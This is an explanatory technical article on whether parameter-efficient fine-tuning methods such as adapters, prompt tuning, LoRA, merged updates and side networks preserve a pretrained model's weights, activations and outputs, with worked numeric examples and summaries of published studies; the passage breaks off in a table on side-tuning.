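# Does parameter-efficient fine-tuning preserve the original model?

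## Pretrained models, fine-tuning and frozen weights

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is a family of methods for adapting a large pretrained neural network. The network's original parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. Fine-tuning adjusts a much smaller set, usually new parameters added inside the network or beside it, and the adapted model uses both sets when it runs.

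Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a language model that Meta offers for download, has about eight billion such numbers. A user who asks it where to buy steroids gets a one-line refusal: "I can't help with that." In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained small add-on files for this model, each of which makes it answer in a different manner. With the sarcastic file loaded, the model still refuses, but teases the user about becoming "the next Arnold Schwarzenegger". With the poetic file, it answers with a refusal about rivers carving stone. The team made eleven personas for each of three models and published the files, so anyone can load one, then switch it off and get the one-line refusal back.

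The eight billion downloaded weights are exactly what they were before fine-tuning, but the system that answers the question is different. "The original model is intact" is therefore true only of the stored file, and a good deal of confusion about PEFT comes from taking it to describe the running system.

### A network as a function

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a very long list of adjustable constants, called parameters. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a parameter as a single real number that is set during training and used in computation. It divides parameters into weights, which multiply other values, and biases, which are added. Most people call both "weights", and the word has that meaning here. The number in a model's name is often its parameter count. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion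 parameters.

For a language model, x is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. In the textbook's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a reply, the software picks a token from this distribution, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the function again. An unchanged model can therefore give different replies to the same prompt, so different replies are weak evidence that they came from different models.

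Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Unlike the weights, which are the same for every input, activations are computed anew each time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Understanding Transformer Internals*, a tutorial from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, presents a transformer's activations as a grid with one column for each token. At the bottom of the column, the network turns the token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms that vector step by step, and at the top the network turns the final vector into a prediction, such as "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model that much of the early PEFT work used as its large test case, has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers.

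The layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Jurafsky and Martin call this running vector the residual stream: each component reads from the stream and adds its output back in. A layer has two main components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward part works on one position at a time. Leaving out a rescaling step before each, a layer computes

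x′ = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

h = x′ + feedforward(x′)

and passes h to the next layer as its input. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

If something changes the running vector at layer 10 of GPT-3, layers 11 to 96 receive different inputs, even though their weights are the same. Attention also carries the difference to later positions in the text. A layer's output depends on both its weights and its input, so a layer with unchanged weights can still produce a different output.

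### Pretraining and full fine-tuning

Weights get their values from training, most of which happens in a long first stage called pretraining. The developer has the network predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. A loss function scores each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. In the example above, the loss is −ln 0.44, about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, about 2.53, if it continues with "that".

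Gradient descent then lowers the average loss. For each weight, a procedure called backpropagation works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in that weight, and the whole collection of these sensitivities is the gradient, ∇L. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In pretraining, Jurafsky and Martin write, "training adjusts all the weights of the network". What the network has learned about grammar, arithmetic or Virginia Woolf is stored jointly across billions of weights, with none reserved for a particular fact or skill.

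Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on new material, such as legal documents or questions paired with good answers. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the best-known PEFT method, describes this as a step from Φ₀, the pretrained weights, to Φ₀ + ΔΦ. The change ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ₀, so each new task produces a complete new set of weights. The ordinary fine-tuning objective has no term that rewards the network for staying close to Φ₀ or for keeping abilities that the new data do not exercise. Losing such abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

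The "original model" is the pretrained network as it stood before the adaptation under discussion, including any earlier fine-tuning. After pretraining, developers usually train chat models to follow instructions and then to prefer some answers over others. Maiya and colleagues started from such an instruction-tuned release of Llama, so the curt refusal about steroids came from earlier fine-tuning.

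### Freezing, and why anyone does it

Freezing a weight means leaving it out of the update step. In PEFT, the function becomes f(x; θ, φ), where θ is the original weights, which are frozen, and φ is a small set of new parameters to train. Each training step still runs the input through the whole network and computes a loss. Backpropagation then carries the gradient through the frozen layers as far as needed to reach φ, and the optimizer updates only φ. Because φ is trained in combination with this particular θ, there is no reason to expect it to work on a different network.

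The methods differ in where they put φ. Adapters are small trained modules inserted between or within the frozen layers, LoRA adds a compact trained correction to chosen weight matrices, and side networks run next to the frozen network.

Jurafsky and Martin use PEFT for any method that updates only part of the parameters, which could include some of the original ones. *One Model, Many Skills* (2026), a paper on adapting models to code analysis, defines it more narrowly, as a method that "keeps all pre-trained weights frozen" and learns only additional parameters. The narrower sense is the one that raises the question of preservation, and it is the one meant here. Software does not always enforce this freezing. In Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, a user can list layers to fine-tune fully alongside the adapter, and those layers are not frozen, according to the documentation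 page *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*.

Weights were frozen mostly to save computing resources. Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than running a model, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to the optimizer, the part of the training software that updates the weights. Common optimizers keep running statistics for every weight they train, but frozen weights don't need them. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA cut training memory for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

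Full fine-tuning also takes a lot of storage. A fully fine-tuned GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, as much as the original. With the LoRA settings Hu and colleagues chose, the trained part takes 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions therefore need about 354 gigabytes, for one copy of the original and a hundred small files, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. A server can also keep the original in memory and swap the small files in and out as requests for different tasks arrive. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), a survey, describes the general case as adding M new parameters to a base model with N parameters, where M ≪ N and is often well under one per cent of N.

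LoRA reduces the memory needed for training, but He et al. point out that, contrary to a common belief, it adds computation during training, and also during use unless the trained weights are merged into the original ones.

Hu and colleagues designed LoRA to do new tasks well while using less memory and disk space. They do not list preserving the original model's behavior among its advantages. If freezing the weights also protects what the network could do before, that is a side effect of saving memory and disk space, and it needs separate evidence.

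### Weights, activations and outputs

When someone adapts a network, its stored weights, its activations for a given input, and its outputs can each change or stay the same. For example, suppose a network has two weights, 2 and 3, and computes 3 × (2 × x). For the input 5, the middle activation is 10 and the output is 30. If a trained part then adds 0.2 × x to the middle value, the activation becomes 11 and the output becomes 33, while the stored weights are still 2 and 3.

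| Network | Stored weights | Activation for x = 5 | Output for x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Original with the addition switched on | 2 and 3, plus a new 0.2 | 11 | 33 |
| Addition folded into the first weight | 2.2 and 3 | 11 | 33 |
| Same network, different weights | 4 and 1.5 | 20 | 30 |
| Original with the addition removed | 2 and 3 | 10 | 30 |

In the second row, both original weights are kept, but the activation and output change. The third row has the same activation and output as the second for every x, but the file on disk no longer contains the number 2. Whether the original weights are "still there" can therefore depend on how the weights are stored, even when this makes no difference to what the system computes. In the fourth row, both weights have changed and the activation has doubled, but the output is the same as the original model's for every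 input because 1.5 × 4 equals 3 × 2.

Every network in the table outputs 0 at x = 0. Agreement on one input is little evidence of agreement on others, and a claim that two models behave alike always applies to some range of inputs, whether or not that range is stated.

A real language model's output can also stay the same to different degrees. The strictest standard requires the whole probability distribution to stay the same. A looser standard requires only that the most probable token stay the same. If the probability of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.40 but remains the highest, software that always picks the top token will write the same word. An even looser standard is an equal score on some test, which two models can reach while getting different questions right.

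A user can also make Llama sarcastic without any training, by putting an instruction to be sarcastic before the question. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights, and that what the network learned from it is lost when the conversation ends. Few people would say that the instruction had turned Llama into another model. An add-on file resembles a prompt in that it leaves the original weights unchanged and can be removed. It resembles fine-tuning in that gradient descent produced it and that, once loaded, it affects every input without appearing in the text. The fact that θ stayed frozen does not settle which resemblance matters more.

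### With the addition on, and with it removed

From here on, "the original model" means f(x; θ), the network before adaptation, and "the combined model" means f(x; θ, φ), the original together with whatever trained additions are active when it runs. The sarcastic Llama is a combined model. Anyone making a claim about preservation needs to specify which of the two models it concerns, and whether it is about weights, activations or outputs.

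Adapters are usually easy to remove. In the Transformers library, one command disables all adapters and another enables them again. The saved file holds only the adapter's weights and a short configuration, which includes the name of the base model to load, so adapting the model does not overwrite the original weights.

Disabling the adapter does not always restore the original model. One LoRA setting also trains the original network's biases, and a model adapted this way will not give the base model's output even with the adapters disabled, according to the documentation of MindNLP, a language-processing library. Some variants, including OLoRA and LoRA-GA, alter the original weights before training begins, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation page. In these cases, disabling the adapter leaves a network that differs from both the original and the combined model, and recovering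 the original requires undoing the alteration or reloading the original file.

Recovering the original model doesn't require PEFT, since anyone who saves a copy before full fine-tuning can go back to it. PEFT saves storage, because a hundred adapted versions can share one copy of the original. A combined model differs from a fully fine-tuned one because it still runs on the original weights, unaltered, as one of its parts. How much of the original model's processing it preserves is a separate matter, which raises three questions.

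The first question is what knowledge a network loses in full fine-tuning, and whether a combined model with a frozen backbone (the original network, held fixed while the added parts train) keeps it. The second is which criteria for being "the same model" an adapted network meets. People may need different criteria when they share a file, license it, test it for safety or report a fault in it. The last question is about explanation. Researchers sometimes modify a network, or train another to imitate it, to find out why the original gives the answers it does. An explanation computed on the changed model is strictly about that model, so someone has to show that it also holds for the original.

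## What adapters and LoRA leave unchanged

Most PEFT methods other than side networks add parameters inside a frozen network or before its input, so the frozen layers receive different inputs. How far this change spreads through the network and how cleanly it can be removed depend on where the method adds its parameters.

### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, put small trained modules into BERT, a Google language model that turns a passage into vectors for tasks such as classification. Each module takes a vector u of d numbers, compresses it to m numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function ψ, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to u:

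adapter(u) = u + W_up ψ(W_down u)

Every layer gets two of these, one after attention and one after the feedforward part. Leaving out the rescaling steps, the layer then computes

x′ = x + adapter₁(attention(x, other positions))

h = x′ + adapter₂(feedforward(x′))

An adapter with a bottleneck of size m, applied to vectors of d numbers, has 2md + d + m parameters, including biases. The smaller version of BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers, so an adapter with a bottleneck of 64 has 99,136 parameters. Two adapters in each of the 12 layers add about 2.4 million parameters, roughly 2% of the network. On GLUE, a set of English-language tests, the larger BERT averaged 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning.

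Training starts with W_up and W_down near zero, so each adapter passes on its input almost unchanged. The combined model therefore starts out nearly identical to the original, then diverges from it during training. Houlsby and colleagues contrast adapters with earlier methods that only read a pretrained network's inner layers. They say adapters "write to the inner layers" and so reconfigure processing through the entire network.

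An adapter can erase some pretrained features despite its skip connection (the "u +" in the formula), because the next step receives only the sum, and the added term can cancel part of u. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) therefore overstates the case when it says that the skip connection ensures these features survive. Suppose u has two coordinates, ψ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the adapter has learned to subtract the first coordinate whenever it is positive. Then (3, 1) and (5, 1) both become (0, 1), and later steps cannot recover the difference from the adapter's output. In Houlsby's design, the outer skip connection still carries the layer's input x past the adapter, so only what attention or the feedforward part has just computed can be lost this way.

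Houlsby and colleagues also removed trained adapters without retraining anything else. Removing them from any single layer lowered accuracy by at most 2%. Removing them from every layer lowered accuracy to the level of always guessing the most common answer, which is 37% on MNLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another) and 69% on CoLA (a test of grammaticality).

That drop occurred because the team had trained a classifier on top of the adapted network, and the classifier could no longer use the activations once the adapters were gone. It does not mean that BERT had forgotten something, since the original BERT had no classifier for either task. It does mean that the small adapters had together changed the activations considerably. The experiment also shows that deleting the adapters does not by itself bring back the original model, because the task classifier is still there.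 The original values for layer normalization, the rescaling step, must also be restored, because Houlsby and colleagues trained new ones for each task that replace the originals while an adapter is in use.

### Prefixes and soft prompts

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, left the layers alone and gave them something extra to attend to. Their method places a few trained vectors to the left of the text, at every layer, as if they were the activations of earlier words. Writing h_i for all the activations at position i and z_i for the token there,

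h_i = P[i] if i is in the prefix

h_i = LM(z_i, h_<i) otherwise

Here P is the trained matrix, and LM is the frozen network, which computes each position from its token and everything to its left. The second line is the original model's rule, with the original weights. But h_<i now includes the prefix, so the activations at every later position can change. For the task of turning a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence, the prefix had about 250,000 numbers, compared with 345 million in the GPT-2 model. Li and Liang had found in preliminary tests that GPT-2 failed at this kind of task when they gave it only an instruction. With the prefix, it did slightly better than a fully fine-tuned copy.

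Prompt tuning is a simpler version. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained vectors only at the input, where word embeddings go. If X is the embedded text and P the trained "soft prompt", the network receives [P; X] instead of X. For the largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, five such vectors contain 20,480 numbers.

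Lester and colleagues argue that prompt tuning differs in kind from an adapter. An adapter modifies the function that acts on the input, whereas prompt tuning works by "leaving the function fixed and adding new input representations". They are right about the network as a function of vectors, because a prompt-tuned model outputs what the original would output for the same vectors, and a model with adapters may not. But a user supplies only text, and the soft prompt changes how the system maps text to answers, just as an adapter does. The user also couldn't reproduce the soft prompt by typing, because its vectors need not match any word.

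The fixed function also limits what a prompt can do. T5 had learned in pretraining to fill gaps in text, marking each gap with a special symbol. Some mid-sized T5 models with soft prompts scored 0% on many tasks because they never produced a valid answer. So Lester and colleagues continued T5's training for up to 100,000 steps on ordinary text continuation before freezing it. In their main experiments, prompt tuning therefore preserves this altered T5 rather than the original.

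### LoRA

LoRA goes back to changing the layers' own computation. It leaves a frozen weight matrix W in place and adds the output of two thin trained matrices:

h = Wx + γBAx

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and γ is a scaling factor, usually α/r for a constant α that the developer picks. In a GPT-3 attention matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, W has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. B starts at zero, so the combined model exactly matches the original when training begins, whereas a model with Houlsby's adapters matches it only approximately.

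A case with two coordinates shows what happens next. Let

W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and x = (1, 1)

so that Wx = (2, 1). Suppose the network's answer is whichever coordinate is larger. The original model picks the first.

Now let training produce B = (0, 3), written as a column, and A = (1, 0), written as a row, with γ = 1. Their product is

BA = [[0, 0], [3, 0]]

and BAx = (0, 3). The combined output is (2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 4), and the network picks the second coordinate. Every entry of W is what it was before. If the software stops adding BAx, the output is (2, 1) again and the answer is the first coordinate.

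Low rank restricts the kinds of change LoRA can make. The added term always lies in the span of B's columns, and it is zero for any input with Ax = 0. In the example, x = (0, 1) gives (0, 1) with or without the update. But low rank doesn't limit the size of the change, since replacing the 3 with 3,000 leaves the rank at one.

In a deeper network, even the original intermediate results disappear. Suppose the (2, 4) goes into a second layer that has the same W and no update. That layer outputs (4, 4). In the original model, it would have received (2, 1) and output (4, 1), which the combined model never computes.

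### Merging the update into the weights

Because Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x, a developer can add the two matrices once and store the sum. In the example the stored matrix becomes

W + BA = [[2, 0], [3, 1]]

The merged model computes the same function for every x, but its file contains only the sum W + BA, not W itself. Nobody can recover W from this file alone, because many different pairs of matrices have the same sum, but someone who also has B and A can subtract their product. Hu and colleagues proposed doing this to switch between tasks.

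Merging the LoRA matrices into the model's weights saves time when the model runs. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that keeping the matrices separate added 24% to the time per generated token on one setup. Bottleneck adapters can't be merged this way, because no single matrix can reproduce two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Hu and colleagues found that such adapters added 21% to 30% to a GPT-2 model's running time on single short inputs.

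Some LoRA variants merge their updates into the pretrained weights during training. ReLoRA, as He and colleagues describe it, does this at the end of each training phase and then starts a new pair of thin matrices. The pretrained weights stay frozen during each phase but change at the end of it, so users have to save the full changed matrices.

Merged and unmerged models are equal in exact arithmetic, but computers round. BF16, the 16-bit format in which many developers release models, has a gap of 1/128, or about 0.0078, between neighboring values from 1 to 2. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 1.5 gives 1.503, which rounds back to 1.5. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how often this happens in an adapted version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, a model with 120 billion parameters. Their update was intentionally very small, meant to correct a few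 habits in coding tasks and leave the rest alone. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighboring values, and only 2.6% of the changes were big enough to alter the stored weight. Merging lost 66% of the update's overall size. In NVIDIA's compressed release of the same model, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit formats, the loss was 93%, and the layers stored in 4 bits did not change at all.

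The update left after merging can point in a different direction from the one training produced, because whether a weight moves depends on how its change compares with the gap between neighboring values the file can store, not on how much the change matters. Sandha and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.26 between the change that reached the file and the one that training had produced, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They also trained an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same data, and it lost most of its benchmark gains after merging. They conclude that testing the unmerged adapter and testing the merged release means testing two different models. Their remedy is to round the weights at every training step, so that training optimizes the values the file will store.

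Merging LoRA into a model's weights can change its outputs substantially. In *Sol-H3* (2026), a project to speed up a video-generation model, merging into BF16 weights shifted the model's prediction by 35% relative to the unmerged version. Storing the merged weights in 32 bits cut the difference to 6.2%. Running the unmerged version in 32-bit arithmetic also shifted its prediction by 6.1%, so most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the calculation was done.

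Merging an adapter into 4-bit weights can erase the adaptation. In the formats Li and colleagues studied, each weight is one of 15 values times a scale that it shares with its neighbors. The obvious way to merge is to convert the weights to ordinary floating-point numbers, add the update and convert back. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to sort bank customers' questions, this cut accuracy from 93.0% to 55.6%. The original weights can already be represented exactly in 4 bits, so when a small update is added and the result is rounded back to 4 bits, it tends to return to the original weight and the update is lost.

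### Whether a merge can be undone

Rounding can make a merge inaccurate without preventing it from being undone. Suppose a merge adds an update δ to a weight w and rounds the result to the nearest value the format allows. The stored number is within half a gap of w + δ, where a gap is the distance between neighboring values in the format. Subtracting δ at high precision gives a number within half a gap of w, which rounds to w. This works even if the merge had no effect on the weight.

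Subtracting a merged update fails to restore the original weight where the gap between representable values changes size. In BF16, this gap is 1/64 just above 2 and 1/128 just below. Merging an update of 0.005 into a weight of 2 gives 2.005, which rounds back to 2. Subtracting 0.005 then gives 1.995, which rounds to 1.992 instead of the original 2. A small weight with a comparatively large update can be lost entirely. For example, a weight of about 0.001 plus an update of 1 rounds to 1, and subtracting the update leaves 0.

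Subtraction is even less dependable after a merge into a 4-bit model, because the conversion recomputes the shared scales, which shifts the grid of values the weights can take. Li and colleagues avoid this by training only the scales and freezing the 4-bit values, which make up roughly 90% of the file. Their merge involves no new rounding, and restoring the old scales recovers the original model exactly. *QA-LoRA* (2023) used a similar method for an older type of compressed model, putting the whole update into stored offsets called zero-points.

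Software can also make a merge harder to undo. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes two merge commands, one that discards the LoRA matrices from memory and one that keeps them so the user can unmerge later. Users who have saved a copy of the original model file don't need to unmerge.

### Adapters that switch on partway through a text

A LoRA adapter normally acts on every token, including the text the user supplied. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, describe a version from IBM that leaves the earlier text alone. In attention, each token produces a key and a value, two vectors that later tokens consult. Activated LoRA computes the keys as

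K_i = x_i W for tokens before the activation point

K_i = x_i (W + Δ) for tokens from that point on

where Δ is the low-rank update, and it treats the values and the remaining attention matrix the same way. A token in these models can draw only on tokens before it, so nothing after the activation point can reach back. Greenewald and colleagues prove that all internal states before that point are identical to the original model's.

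Activated adapters are meant to save time. Servers cache a conversation's keys and values, and switching to an ordinary LoRA adapter means recomputing them for the whole conversation, because the adapter changes them from the first token. An activated adapter can reuse the original model's cache and continue from there, which made some checks of a model's answers up to 35 times faster.

*Glance* (2026) describes a system in which one model both ranks retrieved passages and answers from them, and reports a direct test on a small Qwen model. With an activated adapter, the cached numbers for the shared text matched the original model's bit for bit, while with ordinary LoRA they differed by as much as 8.18. The outputs after activation still differed from the original's, as intended.

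*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes server software in which the original model can also reuse what an adapter request has cached, up to the activation point. If the original model then needs to use text that the adapter generated, it must process that text from scratch. It uses its own weights to do this, but the text may contain words that it might never have generated.

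Fine-tuning can be less effective when it leaves the model's encoding of the earlier text unchanged. Greenewald and colleagues found that activated adapters sometimes need a higher rank than ordinary ones to perform equally well. Their explanation is that ordinary LoRA can change how the model encodes the user's text, adding information that the model will need later. Li and Liang had earlier found that performance fell slightly when they moved their trained vectors from before the input to just after it, where they could affect only the answer. Some of the benefit of these methods apparently comes from changing how the frozen network encodes the input.

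### An adapter fits one version of its base

Freezing the original weights keeps them unchanged during a training run, but their owner can still replace them. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, explains how to train LoRA adapters of about 160 megabytes for the language model built into Apple devices. Developers must train a separate adapter for each version of that model. In a forum thread titled *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked for the tools to retrain an adapter for version 27 of the operating systems and was told that Apple no longer supports adapters as of that release.

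The two-by-two example shows why an update to the base can break an adapter. Suppose the vendor ships a new W whose top-left entry is 5 instead of 2. The input (1, 1) now gives (5, 1). Adding the old BAx gives (5, 4), and the network picks the first coordinate again. The adapter is unchanged and still adds 3 to the second coordinate, but that is no longer enough to change the answer.

### From frozen weights to a preserved model

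The inference from freezing to preservation usually goes by in a sentence. Lester and colleagues write that freezing "prevents the model from modifying its general understanding of language". Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training does not change the original weights.
2. The original weights hold what the model knows and can do.
3. Therefore the model still knows and can do all of it.

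The first premise is true of the standard methods as long as the additions stay separate from the original weights. Merging them makes it false, as do variants such as ReLoRA. Houlsby's adapters satisfy it in storage but replace the original normalization values at run time. The second premise fairly describes the original model running alone. But "the model" in the conclusion can mean either the original model or the combined model.

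The argument is sound for the original model, since anyone who keeps the file and removes every addition still has that model intact. The conclusion doesn't follow for the combined model, because its behavior also depends on the additions. The two-by-two network is a counterexample because its answer changes from the first coordinate to the second even though W is unchanged.

Houlsby and colleagues claim that their model has "perfect memory of previous tasks". This is true in the sense that loading the adapter for an old task, with its classifier and normalization values, restores the old performance exactly. But someone has to know which task an input belongs to and load the matching parts. The claim doesn't cover how well the network performs an old task while a new task's adapter is loaded.

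There is some evidence for a weaker claim, that leaving the original weights unaltered tends to preserve general abilities, even if nothing guarantees it. Li and Liang trained GPT-2 to describe facts from nine subject areas and tested it on five others, scoring its sentences by their overlap with human ones. Full fine-tuning scored 27.7, prefix-tuning 45.6 and adapters 48.3. With a larger GPT-2, the gap between full fine-tuning and prefix-tuning shrank to less than five points. Lester and colleagues trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on six other collections. Prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning on four of them, including by 12.5 points on questions from school textbooks, and lost narrowly on the other two.

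Freezing alone can't explain these results. Li and Liang also tried fine-tuning only the top two layers of GPT-2, which leaves all the others frozen, and this scored 18.9 on the unfamiliar subjects, worse than fine-tuning the whole model. They call the reason for the gains an open question. These experiments measure how well a newly learned task carries over to new material, but finding out whether the combined model can still do what the original did requires comparing the two on the original's own abilities.

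The table sets out what is certain from the construction of each method. "Can change" means that nothing in the method prevents it.

| Method | Original weights in storage | Activations while active | Outputs while active | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapters | Kept, though new normalization values replace the old ones at run time | Can change from the first adapter onward | Can change | Original model, once the old normalization values and output layer are back |
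| Prefix-tuning | Kept | Can change at every position after the prefix | Can change | Original model |
| Prompt tuning | Kept | Can change at every position that attends to the prompt | Can change | Original model |
| LoRA, kept separate | Kept | Can change from the first adapted matrix onward | Can change | Original model |
| Activated LoRA | Kept | Identical before the activation point, can change after it | Can change after the activation point | Original model |
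| LoRA, merged in exact arithmetic | Overwritten | Same as separate LoRA | Same as separate LoRA | Original model, if BA is available to subtract |
| LoRA, merged with rounding | Overwritten wherever the update survives rounding | Can differ from both the original and separate LoRA | Can differ from both | Subtraction can miss some weights; the original file is the safe route |

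## Side networks and the point at which they replace the original model

Adapters and LoRA change what the frozen layers receive or produce. A side network runs next to the frozen backbone and sends nothing back into it, so for a given input every activation in the backbone is the same as in the original model. But the answer comes from the two networks together, or from the side network alone. The backbone can therefore run exactly as the original model did while its output has no effect on what the user sees.

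There are two main designs for side networks. In side-tuning, the frozen backbone and the side network process the input separately, and the output is a weighted average of the two. In ladder side-tuning, a small network takes in the backbone's activations layer by layer and makes the prediction itself. An older design, the progressive network, already had a frozen backbone with one-way connections to a new network.

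### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, wanted one system to learn a series of video games without losing the earlier ones. They trained a network, which they call a column, on one game and froze it. For the next game they added a new column with random weights, whose layers also receive the activations of the earlier column. Layer i of column k computes

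h_i^(k) = f( W_i^(k) h_{i−1}^(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_i^(k:j) h_{i−1}^(j) )

W holds the weights within the column, U holds the connections from an earlier column j, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum covers only earlier columns, so nothing from column 2 enters column 1, and column 1 performs on its game exactly as before. This guarantee depends on both the frozen weights and the one-way connections. LoRA also freezes the original weights, but its additions feed into later frozen layers.

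Rusu and colleagues scored each method by its performance throughout training, setting the score of a single network trained on the game from scratch at 100. On altered versions of Pong, two-column networks averaged 209 and full fine-tuning averaged 181. On a set of Atari games, the two methods scored almost the same, at 132 and 133. The number of parameters grows with the square of the number of columns, because each new column connects to all the earlier ones. Someone also has to specify which game is being played so that the software uses the right column.

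### Side-tuning

Zhang, Sax and colleagues (2019), in *Side-Tuning*, removed the connections between layers and combined the networks only at the end:

R(x) = αB(x) + (1 − α)S(x)

B(x) is the output of the frozen base network, S(x) is the output of the side network, and α is a blending weight learned along with S. A small task-specific readout then turns the blended output R(x) into an answer. The side network starts as a copy of the base or, if it has a different structure, as a network trained to imitate the base.

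The method uses only the base's output, so the base need not be a neural network. In one experiment, the team used the true curvature of the surfaces in each picture as B(x) and trained side networks on top of it.

Their main tests gave the system a sequence of tasks, with a new side network for each. The iCIFAR test divides 100 categories of small photographs into ten tasks of ten categories. The iTaskonomy test has twelve different jobs, such as finding edges, estimating which way surfaces face and naming objects. Among the methods they compared was elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which keeps training a single network but penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. For one earlier task, the penalty is proportional to

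Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ̂_i)²

where θ̂_i is the weight's value at the end of that task and F_i is an estimate of its importance.

On iTaskonomy, side-tuning had the best average rank of six methods, 1.33, ahead of progressive networks at 2.42 and EWC at 5.25. On iCIFAR, progressive networks came first at 1.10, followed by side-tuning at 2.20 and EWC at 2.70. Side-tuning's error on each task stayed flat while the system learned later ones. EWC got worse at earlier tasks and learned later tasks less well, because the penalties accumulated.

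Side-tuning trained fewer parameters than EWC, with 259,000 against 683,000 on iCIFAR and 11.0 million against 24.6 million on iTaskonomy. Side-tuning's counts leave out the frozen base, which the system still has to store and run. On iCIFAR, EWC's 683,000 parameters are the base network, so a side-tuned system holds about 942,000 parameters for the ten tasks, more than EWC.

### Knowing which task is being asked

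The flat error curves follow from the design. For task t, the system computes

D_t(α_t B(x) + (1 − α_t) S_t(x))

where D_t is the readout. Training on task 5 changes D₅, α₅ and S₅, none of which appears in the formula for task 1, so performance on task 1 cannot move whatever the data are. Twelve entirely separate networks would not forget anything either, and in the iTaskonomy results their error curves coincide with side-tuning's. The experiments are informative about how well side-tuning learns each task and how many parameters it needs, but they could hardly have come out differently on forgetting.

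As with Houlsby's adapters, the guarantee depends on loading the right parts. Zhang and colleagues assume that each input comes labeled with its task. In iCIFAR, each readout can output only its own ten categories, so a photograph from task 3 will be misclassified if it goes to the side network for task 7, even though the network for task 3 is intact.

van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, measured how much this assumption matters. They taught small networks to recognize handwritten digits in five stages, two digits at a time. When the test revealed which pair a digit came from, EWC scored 98.64%. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, EWC scored 20.01%, and a network with no protection against forgetting scored 19.90%. A network that recognizes only the last pair it learned would score about 20%, since that pair makes up about a fifth of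 the test.

They also tried a method that reserves a random subset of units for each task. It scored 99.10% when the pair was given at test time, but they could not run it otherwise because it needs the task's identity to select the right units. The methods that did well without this information mixed old examples, stored or generated, into later training, and the best reached 94.57%.

The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) divides the harder problem into identifying which task an input belongs to and then solving that task. Suppose a selector picks the right side network 90% of the time, and that network answers correctly 98% of the time. If a wrong pick always gives a wrong answer, the system is right about 88% of the time (0.90 × 0.98). If the selector is a network that learns one task after another, it can forget, and the side networks' immunity to forgetting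 doesn't prevent this.

Often the task is clear from the app being used, so a company that runs a translation app and a billing app can attach a different side network to each. But if the app is a chatbot that takes any question, the task has to be identified some other way.

The same reasoning applies to language models with a separate adapter for each task. *CRMA* (2026) reports that this arrangement showed zero drift "by construction" in experiments on Mistral-7B with a frozen backbone. When all the tasks shared a single LoRA adapter, later training overwrote what the adapter had learned earlier, because freezing the backbone does not protect an adapter that continues to train.

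### When the blend leaves the original out

At α = 1, side-tuning outputs B(x), and only the readout is new. This is feature extraction, the old practice of training a classifier on top of a fixed network. At α = 0, it outputs S(x) and ignores the base. If the side network has the same structure as the base and started as a copy of it, this amounts to full fine-tuning with the original file kept on disk, even though every original weight is frozen.

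Suppose that for some input B(x) = (2, 1) and S(x) = (0, 5), and that the answer is whichever coordinate is larger. Then

R = α(2, 1) + (1 − α)(0, 5) = (2α, 5 − 4α)

The first coordinate, the original's choice, wins when 2α > 5 − 4α, which means α > 5/6.

| α | Blended output | Coordinate chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | First |
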